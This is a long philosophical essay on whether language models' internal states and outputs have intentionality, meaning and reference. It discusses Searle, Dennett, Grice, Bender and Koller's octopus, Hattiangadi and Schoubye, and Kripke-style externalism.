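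Perception is harder for them to explain. Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but can often point to a light there when an experimenter makes them guess. In ordinary vision, the brain works out distance partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Nobody is aware of those differences as such, and probably nobody could be. Yet vision scientists say that the brain states that register them carry information about depth, and they explain some illusions by saying that such a state misrepresents depth. Taken literally, this means that states that probably could never become conscious have content.

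Searle would say that scientists who attribute content to unconscious states are speaking figuratively. Scientists do sometimes speak that way, as when a biochemistry textbook says that an enzyme "corrects its own errors". Few people take this to mean that the enzyme has thoughts. Dennett cites the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who says that we can replace any such remark about a molecule with a purely physical description of manageable length. Depth perception seems different. A description of every neuron involved wouldn't show what different brains have in common when they misjudge the same distance. So it is reasonable to think that some unconscious states do have content. If they do, we can't conclude that a machine's states have no content of their own just because it has no experiences.

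### The coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett rejects the idea that human minds have a special, unborrowed kind of intentionality. He starts with a device that clearly lacks it, a soft-drink machine made in the United States. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine's detector goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, which we might read as "this is a US quarter". A metal slug sometimes puts it into Q too, but this counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers and owners want quarters. Physically, the detector just accepts objects with a certain size, weight and composition.

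Now someone ships the detector to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't tell them apart. The detector works as before, but it should now accept quarter-balboas, and US quarters count as slugs. When the first quarter-balboa goes in, does the detector correctly recognise it or mistake it for a US quarter? Dennett says this depends on whether someone in Panama, such as the local Pepsi franchise holder, chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, though people may soon find a use for it. Giving the detector a memory of its American years wouldn't settle the question.

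Few people would object to this account of vending machines. The dispute starts when Dennett applies it to people. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet where he sees an animal that looks just like a horse but isn't one. Philosophers who believe in original intentionality say there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly thinks he sees a horse or thinks something else, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, just as there is none for the detector.

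### A robot built to keep its owner alive

To make this more convincing, Dennett asks you to suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You plan to sleep until 2401 in a refrigerated capsule, which will need power and protection, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could put it in one well-chosen place, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger. Since you'll be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may also have to compete or form alliances with robots protecting other sleepers. It will need to monitor its own states and will be able to report on them. It may take up projects you never thought of, and another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you.

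On the view Dennett is attacking, the robot's planning and deciding are still only borrowed from you, because you built it for your own ends. He then argues as follows:

1. Suppose that no artefact, however sophisticated, has anything but derived intentionality.
2. Then the robot has only derived intentionality, though it plans, learns from its errors and comments on its own states.
3. Natural selection shaped human beings in much the same way. In Richard Dawkins's phrase, we are "survival machines" for our genes, which can't look after their own interests quickly or intelligently.
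4. We can have aims that go against our genes' interests, but the robot can also have aims that go against yours, so this doesn't distinguish us from it.
5. So our intentionality is derived in the same sense as the robot's.

Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that our real thoughts would get their aboutness from genes, which have only the as-if kind because they don't literally want anything. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, although nothing in the process represented that reason. He thinks the chain of derived aboutness ends in such a process, which works for reasons without having thoughts. Natural selection also left no record of what our inner states are really for, so he says that where two accounts of a state's purpose are equally good, nothing makes one of them right.

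### Can natural selection lend anything?

A natural reply is that natural selection has no intentions, so our intentionality can't derive from it. It makes sense to say that the sentence about Napoleon gets its meaning from people, because people have thoughts about him. But genes have no thoughts about Paris from which mine could get their content. *Defending Non-Derived Content* adds that even if we are born with some representations, they aren't representations for our genes, which don't use them. It also finds four different claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no original intentionality anywhere. It argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, because if there were no distinction, it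 would be odd to insist that our intentionality is derived.

Being built by someone is also different from being interpreted by someone. The word "rain" would mean snow if everyone began using it for snow. But if someone declared that the robot's signal for a cliff ahead now meant "lunch", the robot would still turn away from cliffs, and it's hard to believe that the signal would now be about lunch. The owner's purposes explain how the robot came to exist, and perhaps why it has such a signal, but the robot doesn't need anyone to keep interpreting its signals in the right way.

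This reply works against the first step of Dennett's argument. If original intentionality only means aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation or use, then people can have it whatever their evolutionary history, because natural selection isn't an agent. But then nothing obvious stops the robot from having it too, so someone who uses this reply to defend human intentionality gives up the claim that no artefact could have it.

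Dennett can still say that purposes don't give a state one exact content. He mentions that many animals have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left–right symmetry, probably because other animals look symmetrical when seen head-on. There may be no exact answer to whether a fish's detector signals a predator, a predator or a mate, or just that something is looking at it. But the signal clearly isn't about the weather, and that doesn't depend on anyone's decision, so its content can be somewhat vague without being borrowed.

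### States that came from training

Suppose a language model has an internal pattern that becomes active when a text is about Paris and helps produce the model's answers about the city. The developers chose the training data and objective, but nobody decided that this pattern would stand for Paris.

Searle would deny that the pattern has intrinsic intentionality, because the model is running a program and doesn't have the causal powers of a brain. But he shouldn't say that it has derived intentionality either, at least until researchers find it and start using it as a sign of what the model is processing. Until then nobody uses or interprets it, so by his own classification it has only as-if intentionality, like the thirsty lawn. English speakers do use the model's printed words, so the claim that language models have "only derived intentionality" fits those words much better than the internal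 states.

According to phenomenal intentionality theorists, the pattern is about Paris in the basic sense only if the model has experiences, however the pattern arose. Having some experience wouldn't be enough, since a creature might feel warmth without having any thoughts about France. Dennett would ask what the pattern does for the system, as he would of a pattern in a brain. On his account, the developers, the training process and later users all help settle what the pattern is for, though they may not settle it exactly.

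The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose reply Dennett reports, drew the line at learning. He thought that an artefact could come to have original intentionality but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. The functions that engineers plan for its states are only assigned, but states can acquire functions of their own as the machine learns from its surroundings. That sounds promising for a trained model. Dennett objected that if learning can give a state its content, so can natural selection, and he agreed with Jerry Fodor that no whistle blows to mark the end of learning and the start of use. For many language models something like a whistle does blow, when the developers stop adjusting the weights, though they often start again. It is less clear whether text counts as surroundings in Dretske's sense. (Philosophers who explain content by what learning or evolution selected a state to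 do have worked this idea out further.)

Keshet thinks that any aboutness language models have is derived. For example, he says a model may claim that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, with no way to reconcile the two claims or treat either as binding. If he is right, this counts against the idea that the model has a settled commitment about promises. But people also contradict themselves, and two claims can contradict each other only if both mean something. He also points out that models that take in images often neglect them and answer from patterns in text. This suggests that the models aren't very sensitive to the images, but it doesn't show that whatever content their states have comes from us.

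Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but it doesn't answer functionalists, who care about what happens between input and output. Keshet also requires that the system take its actions as its own. That may well matter for moral responsibility, but a system's states could be about something even if the system didn't meet this requirement. Other philosophers look for the source of original intentionality in a speaker's standing, meaning whether others can hold the speaker to what they say.

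*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) claims more cautiously that there is no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's argument that a model's words can have intentionality because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. It replies that even if Grindrod is right, the argument concerns the words and leaves open whether the model has mental states. This reply is correct, but it is not evidence that the model lacks them.

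*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that derived intentionality need not be a fundamental difference between ChatGPT's meanings and ours, because human words don't get their meaning from each speaker's intentions either. On that view, a person's sentence about Paris would have the same status as a chatbot's, but the person might still have thoughts about Paris that the chatbot lacks.

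Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves the origin of intentionality to later work, but argues that the rule book in Searle's room contains intelligence that operates without its author. Someone had to understand Chinese to write the book, but the finished book can answer questions its author never thought of. For arithmetic, a finite book can't list the answers to infinitely many possible questions, so it must contain a general method. We don't say that a student who learned arithmetic from a teacher is merely following instructions, and Choi thinks we shouldn't say it of the book. The comparison shows that knowledge can come from someone else and still belong to the person who has it, but it doesn't show that the book has any knowledge. A defender of original intentionality will say that the student knows what the numerals stand for, while the book's marks stand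 for numbers only to its readers.

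## Must a speaker have intentions for its words to mean anything?

The writer of a letter means something by it, while the marks in a rule book may mean something only to its readers. The British philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Meaning* (1957) that words mean what they do because of what people intend when they use them. If he was right, a machine without intentions can't mean anything by what it prints, even if every sentence is true.

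### Spots, bells and headlights

Grice distinguished natural meaning, as in "Those spots mean measles," from non-natural meaning, as in "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full." It makes no sense to say that the spots mean measles but the patient doesn't have it. But the rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Words have non-natural meaning, so a speaker can use them to say something false.

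Grice argued against explaining non-natural meaning by cause and effect. On such an account, a sign might mean that it is raining if people tend to produce it when they believe it is raining, and if it tends to make others believe so too. But people also tend to put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and anyone who sees them do it will probably conclude that they are. Putting on the coat still doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" as a sentence would.

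He looked instead at what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. To mean something by an utterance, the speaker must:

1. intend to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief;
2. intend the audience to recognise that intention;
3. intend this recognition to help produce the effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off, and to realise that she is trying to make you believe it. She expects this realisation to give you a reason to believe it, since she would hardly want you to think your lights were off if they were on. So she means that your lights are off, and she could mean it even if nobody had ever used headlights this way.

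Grice added the second and third conditions because of cases that lack them. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect that man, but doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because the trick works only if the detective doesn't notice the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever she thought Herod intended, so he has let her know that John is dead without telling her. For the same reason, showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man differs from showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph could convince him even if he found it by accident, but he will take the drawing seriously only if he thinks someone drew it to inform him.

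### From speakers to words

No single speaker decides what "rain" means in English, even if a driver can decide what she means by a flash. As a first attempt, Grice suggested that an expression's standing meaning is roughly what people in general intend to achieve by using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later said that the members of a group share procedures for using sentences with particular intentions. Because there are infinitely many sentences, they can't learn a separate procedure for each one and must build sentence procedures from procedures for words and for ways of combining them.

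David Lewis explained how a group could come to share such practices without anyone laying them down. He defined a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the left is one example. He thought a population speaks a language when its members, by convention, try to say only what is true in that language and trust one another to do the same.

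Stephen Schiffer's book *Meaning* (1972) put together the parts of a programme that, as Reiland describes it in *Meanings and Other Things*, analysed linguistic meaning in terms of speaker meaning, and speaker meaning in terms of intention. Its supporters ultimately hoped to explain intention in non-mental terms. On this account, thoughts have content first and words get their content from thoughts. Other philosophers reverse this order.

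If this is right, a chatbot that prints "The capital of France is Paris" means by it that Paris is the capital only if it intends to have some effect on the user and expects the user's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. That requires beliefs and intentions, including some about other minds.

The printed sentence may still have a meaning. Grice noticed that a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, though it would be odd to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by that particular change. He thought the meaning still depended in some way on somebody's intentions, though obviously not the light's. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence could have the meaning that English speakers have given it even if the chatbot means nothing by it.

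### How well does the theory stand up?

A speaker can satisfy the three conditions without telling anyone anything, as in a kind of counterexample P. F. Strawson described in 1964. Suppose a woman wants a friend to believe that a house has rats, so she releases some there while he watches from a hiding place. She knows he is watching, but he doesn't know that she knows. She expects him to reason that she wouldn't go to such trouble to convince him unless the house really had rats. She has all three intentions, yet she hasn't told him that the house has rats, because he thinks she is acting in secret. Adding a fourth intention that she must want him to recognise doesn't solve the problem, because a more elaborate trick could meet that condition too.

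In Searle's counterexample, an American soldier is captured by Italians who know no German. Hoping they will take him for a German officer, he recites the one line of German poetry he remembers from school, which asks whether they know the land where the lemon trees bloom. Whatever he intends, the line doesn't mean "I am a German officer". So an intention can't by itself give words a meaning that conflicts with the conventions for using them.

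The conditions also seem too strong. A pupil who tells an examiner the date of a battle isn't trying to make the examiner believe it. Grice later allowed for this by requiring only that a speaker who states something intend the hearer to think the speaker believes it. But people also write things they intend nobody to read.

A more general worry is that nobody goes through all this reasoning to say that the door is closed. Young children talk, and they surely don't form intentions about whether others recognize their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines demigods who program language into a race of creatures, so that when one makes certain sounds, another forms the right belief. The programming would explain their conversation, and any reasoning about intentions would add nothing to the explanation. Grice replied that his conditions describe an ideal that actual speakers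 rarely reach. We can still explain what they say as rational if they would have said the same thing after thinking it through and could justify it in those terms if asked. A chatbot can also produce a justification on request, but we would need to know whether it has anything to do with why the chatbot gave its answer.

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued in 2015 that Grice had the order wrong, because the most basic intention to mean something already presupposes conventional meaning. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, replies that the evidence from language acquisition supports Grice. For example, infants point to get an adult's attention before they can talk, which looks like communication without a language. A language model, by contrast, starts with an enormous record of conventional usage and has never tried to communicate anything before. Devitt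 (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, goes further than Lepore and Stone and denies that communicative intentions constitute even speaker meaning.

Schiffer himself gave up the programme and devoted much of his second book, *Remnants of Meaning* (1987), to arguing against it. One of his main reasons was that he could find no satisfactory account of sentences about belief, such as "James believes there are tigers in India". In *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning* (2017), he adds a simpler objection, that virtually every utterance is vague and the programme "collapses" when it tries to accommodate this. Roughly, the analysis requires the speaker to intend an exact proposition, but someone who says that a boy is tall has no exact height in mind. Schiffer thinks every rival theory has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer one of them.

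### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a broadly Gricean view to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of intents people can use them to convey. Intents are about things outside language, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A model trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents, so they argued that it cannot learn the relation between them.

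This is the point of their story about the octopus that taps an undersea cable. Two people on separate desert islands use the cable to write to each other, until the octopus cuts it and answers one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk, and when the islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it might get away with praising the idea. But when a bear attacks, the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

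The octopus story is out of date as a forecast of what a model could say. A current chatbot can give usable advice about bears because, unlike the octopus, it was trained on plenty of writing about them. But the argument from the definition doesn't depend on that forecast. If meaning is a relation to intents, and nothing in the text supplies the intents, then a better answer doesn't supply them either. The second premise is the weak point, because people usually write for some purpose and often say what it is. A text may therefore contain a good deal of evidence about what its writer was trying to do.

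Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no meaning because no communicative intent lies behind it. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green replies that a missing intention would show only that the machine doesn't mean anything by its words, not that the words lack their meaning in English. To argue that the words keep that meaning, Green uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as belonging to a vocabulary and a grammar. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar can utter "Mbwa anabweka" as a noun followed by a verb without knowing that it means "the dog barks", and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. But dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters wouldn't form words. Green concludes that language models, because they are sensitive to grammar, produce real words with their usual meanings.

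### Bats and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that literal meaning comes so cheaply. They argue from two premises:

1. A language model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of those kinds.

They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though the sentence is true on her hearers' reading. So her intention, and not the most reasonable interpretation, settles what "bat" meant. If she couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be strange for her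 to say the sentence. She could repeat it after overhearing it, without knowing which kind the earlier speaker meant, but then that speaker's intention would settle the meaning.

The same thing happens with pronouns and with words like "tall". In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could refer to either woman. Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is tall for his age but not for a human being. In each case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, the speaker's intention determines what the speaker has said, so a language model without intentions that printed the sentence about the glasses wouldn't have said anything.

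These examples might show only that intentions choose between meanings that words already have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore extend the argument to all words:

1. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and people could interpret them in infinitely many ways.
2. Conventions fix their standing meanings, but which conventions a community has is arbitrary.
3. A language serves for communication only if speakers and hearers converge on an interpretation.
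4. When a speaker uses a word, the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply.

"There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the luggage space of a car. When a speaker, Sita, says this, her intention determines which variety she is speaking. But she can't mean whatever she likes, because in Toronto she couldn't expect her hearers to think of a car. She needs an intention to express something, and some beliefs about what the words mean in the language and how others are likely to interpret them.

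The example also exposes a gap in Green's reply. "There is something in the boot" has the same grammar in London as in Toronto, so sensitivity to grammar can't determine what "boot" means. The context of a chatbot's answer might determine it, through clues such as the user's spelling or an earlier remark about a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that such clues are only evidence of what a speaker intends. Grice used context in much the same way, pointing out that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

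Even if choosing a reading requires intentions, a sentence produced without them might be ambiguous rather than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this because they assume that a speaker can express a single proposition, and they count an output as meaningless if nothing determines which proposition it expresses. But if Schiffer is right about vagueness, people's utterances hardly ever express exactly one proposition. "Malik is quite tall" doesn't, even when we know that the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and nobody concludes that it is meaningless. The argument better supports the claim that some of a model's outputs have no definite reading.

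### Implicit attitudes

Ordinary speakers don't think about conventions, so the attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are implicit. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in a system of concepts that correspond to the expressions she understands and reflect their meanings. She has two concepts for "bat", one for the animal and one for the equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say that a bat is stuck in the window, she thereby has an implicit intention to communicate something about an animal.

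This is a much weaker requirement than Grice's, because the speaker doesn't have to intend anyone to recognise an intention. It avoids much of the objection about young children, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, since a machine would need only the right internal states with the right effects on its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even these. Their four reasons concern how models encode text, what else the same networks can process, how developers train them, and how they produce an answer.

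The software that splits text into tokens chooses them for efficiency, so a frequent string such as "ea" may become a token even though it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that this loses information about which units are meaningful. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so a state involving that vector couldn't determine which one the model's output was about.

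That is true only of the generic vector the network starts with, before attention brings in information from other tokens. If the user has just asked about flying mammals, the later vectors for "bat" can carry information from the question and differ from those the network would compute in a conversation about cricket. In a model that writes from left to right, a token draws only on the tokens before it. If "A bat is stuck in the window" opened the conversation, the vector for "bat" would not favour either reading, but the vectors for later words could. People face similar ambiguity, because "bat" sounds the same in both senses and speech has no reliable gaps between words. A listener's brain has to use context to work out the words and their meanings.

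So the argument from the shared vector fails, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a broader one. Even if a network had separate vectors for the two kinds of bat, they say, we could still interpret those vectors in infinitely many ways. But we could say the same of the firing patterns in Sita's brain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has implicit beliefs about English because her internal units correlate systematically with what English expressions mean. If that is enough for Sita, we have to find out by experiment whether a model has such units. The corrected argument leaves the burden of proof on anyone who says a model has them, but it no longer rules out that one could.

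They point out that the same architecture also learns from images, proteins and brain scans, and say that it has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. This may be true of a network before training, but training on English produces different weights from training on fish brain activity. They also accept that a child can use words competently without having the concept of meaning, so it is unclear why a model would need to know that its data are linguistic.

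They add that developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. This argument is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Predicting a text well may require keeping track of whether it is about animals or sport. Still, nothing in pretraining rewards a model for getting a point across to anyone. Later training on answers that people have ranked for helpfulness comes closer to doing so.

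The last reason is a comparison with how Sita answers a question. When someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she understands the names, remembers that the F train runs from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and says so because she wants to answer sincerely. A model computes probabilities over tokens, picks one, and repeats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. But they describe Sita by her thoughts and the model by its computations, and a description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention the F train either.

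They have a better point about randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a model chooses a token other than the most probable one. When Sita hesitates between two wordings, both express the same thought, but a model may choose between tokens that lead to contradictory answers. It can therefore give a true answer to a question one time and a false answer the next. This is evidence that the model had not settled what to convey before it began to write, but it can't show that the answer is meaningless. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most probable token each time, and it would be strange if lowering the setting to zero gave its words a meaning they had lacked.

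### Why meaningless words would still be useful

People learn a lot from chatbots' answers, which would be surprising if those answers were meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers supply the meaning. They adapt an example of Hilary Putnam's, in which an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader, Sita, may read it automatically and think of either the animal or the club, but she will agree that the ant hasn't said anything. She is in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning."

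Readers do the same with a chatbot. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot prints that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer is relevant and likely to be informative only with that meaning. This is the most useful reading, but on their view no fact about the output makes it the correct one.

This explains how a reader chooses an interpretation, but not why the chosen one is so often true, when a reader would learn little about windows from the trails of ants. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that a model picks up statistical patterns that go along with true sentences. Its output would then be something like Grice's spots, a symptom from which people can draw conclusions. That is consistent, but people also call a chatbot's wrong answers false, and spots are never false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that such an answer is false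 only on the reading we pretend it has.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what she wrote, but a model doesn't copy its training text. Suppose a community wrote the same strings as English speakers but meant different things by them. A model trained on their texts would learn the same weights as one trained on English, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model responds to statistics and not to meaning. But the two models would still have learned from people who meant different things, and some philosophers think a word can inherit its reference through that kind of history alone.

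### What experiments can show about intention

An implicature is something a speaker conveys that is not part of what the words mean. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on petrol and someone answers that there is a station round the corner. The driver can infer that the station is probably open, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. The person answering can cancel the implicature by adding "but I don't know whether it's open."

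In 2023 Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models could draw such inferences. In one example, the model had to say whether the reply "I wore gloves" to the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" meant yes or no. Models in three of the four categories tested performed close to chance. Those in the fourth, which developers had trained further on examples of people's instructions, did much better. In the same year Alisa Liu and colleagues asked models to spell out the different readings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts, compared with 90% of the readings in the researchers' own dataset. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence of how current models perform.

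Even a perfect score would show only that a model can work out what someone else probably meant. That is relevant to Bender and Koller's doubt that a system trained only on text could recover intents. But a system could be good at working out other people's intentions without having any of its own. A low score isn't evidence that a system has no intentions either, since people who often miss hints still mean what they say.

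Looking inside a model gives better evidence of whether it has settled on a reading. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, found that on certain tasks language models link each thing to its attributes by adding a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors for both. A mechanism like this could assign the red glasses to Maya rather than Sita inside the model, before anyone reads the sentence. Researchers could run a similar test on "bat" by changing the internal state that seems to carry the animal reading and checking whether the rest of the answer switches from caves to cricket.

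A positive result would be a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because something in the model would then select a reading and explain its later output, which is most of what they require of Sita. They could still deny that the state is about bats. Grice would instead want evidence that the model was trying to get something across to someone. A person who is doing that usually rephrases when the listener misunderstands and stops once the listener understands. Chatbots often rephrase too, but they may have learned to do so from conversations in which people did. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether anything in the model is tracking what the user has understood.

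## Can a language model's words refer without any intentions of its own?

A language model's words might refer to things even if the model isn't trying to tell its users anything. People often refer to things they know almost nothing about, and on a widely held view they can do so because of the history of the words they use. A model learns its words from texts that share this history.

### One false sentence about Peano

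Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the speaker's beliefs about them. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when they say so, and what they say is false. Kripke was rejecting theories like the one Searle once defended, on which "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of a cluster of descriptions, such as "the teacher of Alexander".

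*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) gives a similar case. Luke, a student, has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But the message is false because Peano didn't prove that arithmetic is incomplete.

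Kripke's explanation is that somebody first gives a thing a name, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Luke's "Peano" refers to the man at the start of the chain that reached Luke through the article.

Putnam extended the idea beyond names. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. In another of his cases, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech." Her statement is false because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Views like these are versions of semantic externalism,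 which holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

### Words that come with a history

Sceptics often argue that a model trained on text gets only forms, and that forms don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have already used the forms in the training text to refer to things, and that those uses can fix what the forms refer to even if the model has no access to them. Luke also had no access to the history of the name "Peano", and he was wrong about Peano. So if a model trained on the same article outputs that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, its sentence may be a false claim about Peano, as Luke's was.

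This reply shows that a word can refer to something even when its user hasn't learned what that thing is. It doesn't show that Bender and Koller's octopus could learn what a coconut is. They asked whether a system could learn the relation between words and things, and Luke hasn't learned much about that relation in Peano's case, since he couldn't pick Peano out from a group of mathematicians. The reply also concerns only what the word refers to, so it leaves open whether the model itself refers to Peano, as a speaker does.

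Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Luke, a speaker in their example, belongs to such a community, unlike ants that happen to trace the name in the sand. Membership may require drawing some of the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree, but language models are better placed to learn connections between words than anything else.

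They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" If he wrote something about Peano, most people would agree that he had referred to Peano, although he has never seen or touched anything outside the chamber. This is a good reply to the view that reference requires sensory contact. But Izzy presumably wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that a system with no intentions could refer.

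### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, because he thought a causal chain alone wasn't enough to preserve the name's reference. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name would come from other people's uses of it, but it would refer to the aardvark and not to the emperor. A model without intentions would fail Kripke's requirement.

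Mandelkern and Linzen say that if referring requires certain intentions, the requirement must be one that young children can meet. They leave open whether a language model could meet it.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that current models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, his later reply to Green, he explains that a speaker's intention matters only because it ensures that a new use of a name continues the old one. People need the intention because they can choose whether to continue an existing use. A model can't choose, and its developers have built it to use words as its training texts do, so its design ensures that continuity instead.

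Koch seems right about what the intention is for, but "continue the existing use" doesn't determine which use to continue. If a user mentions that she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, a chatbot will probably recommend ants and termites. It has followed her use of the name rather than the far more common one in its training text. Its "Napoleon" is still borrowed, but the model's general design doesn't explain why it is borrowed from her. Either the conversation or something in the model must determine whose use it continues.

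A similar problem affects a 2021 proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, which doesn't require a system to have any attitudes in order to refer. On their account, a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model might then refer to a famous boxer whenever it printed "Muhammad", even when giving some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a good reason to reject the view that training data alone determines what a model's words refer to.

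*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* goes further and denies that Kripke's chains reach the model. It argues that training treats people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone who counted how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would use Kant's writing in the same way, without regard to what he meant. On this view, the outputs are still meaningful because the developers designed the system to give true and relevant answers, much as a thermostat's display can be true although the thermostat intends nothing. But the comparison with counting leaves out how much a model's output depends on the subject of its training texts. Replacing the philosophy books with cookery books would leave the count of "and" unchanged, but a model trained on them would have nothing to print about Kant. The essay grants that training builds up an implicit semantics and conception of the world.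 It also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, though in one quoted answer ChatGPT attributes these descriptions to published documents, not introspection.

Green would avoid the question by relying on grammar. Koch replies that this reintroduces intentions, because Austin required a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language. In an example Koch takes from Reiland, someone who knows English coughs and happens to make a noise just like "go", but she hasn't said the word. But a model's output isn't an accident like a cough, so the example doesn't show that only an intention could make the difference between saying a word and just making its sound.

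Others argue that a speaker doesn't need an intention each time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Pepp (2025) for the view that a model's outputs can have derived meaning, as a photocopy does, without any communicative intentions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on a related argument from Emma Borg (2008) that intentions may explain how a convention arose, but not every later speaker needs them to follow it. A model's words could then be meaningful even if nothing in the model had original intentionality.

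Hattiangadi and Schoubye do require an intention, but only the implicit kind they required of Sita. A reader who picks up "Peano" from a web page defers to the page's author by acquiring a concept there and expressing it when she uses the name. If she later calls her aardvark "Peano", she needs a second concept, which explains her remarks about the aardvark. They deny that models have anything of this kind. But a chatbot that recommends termites for an aardvark called "Napoleon" must be processing the name differently from one that is describing the Battle of Waterloo. It is less clear whether that amounts to having two concepts.

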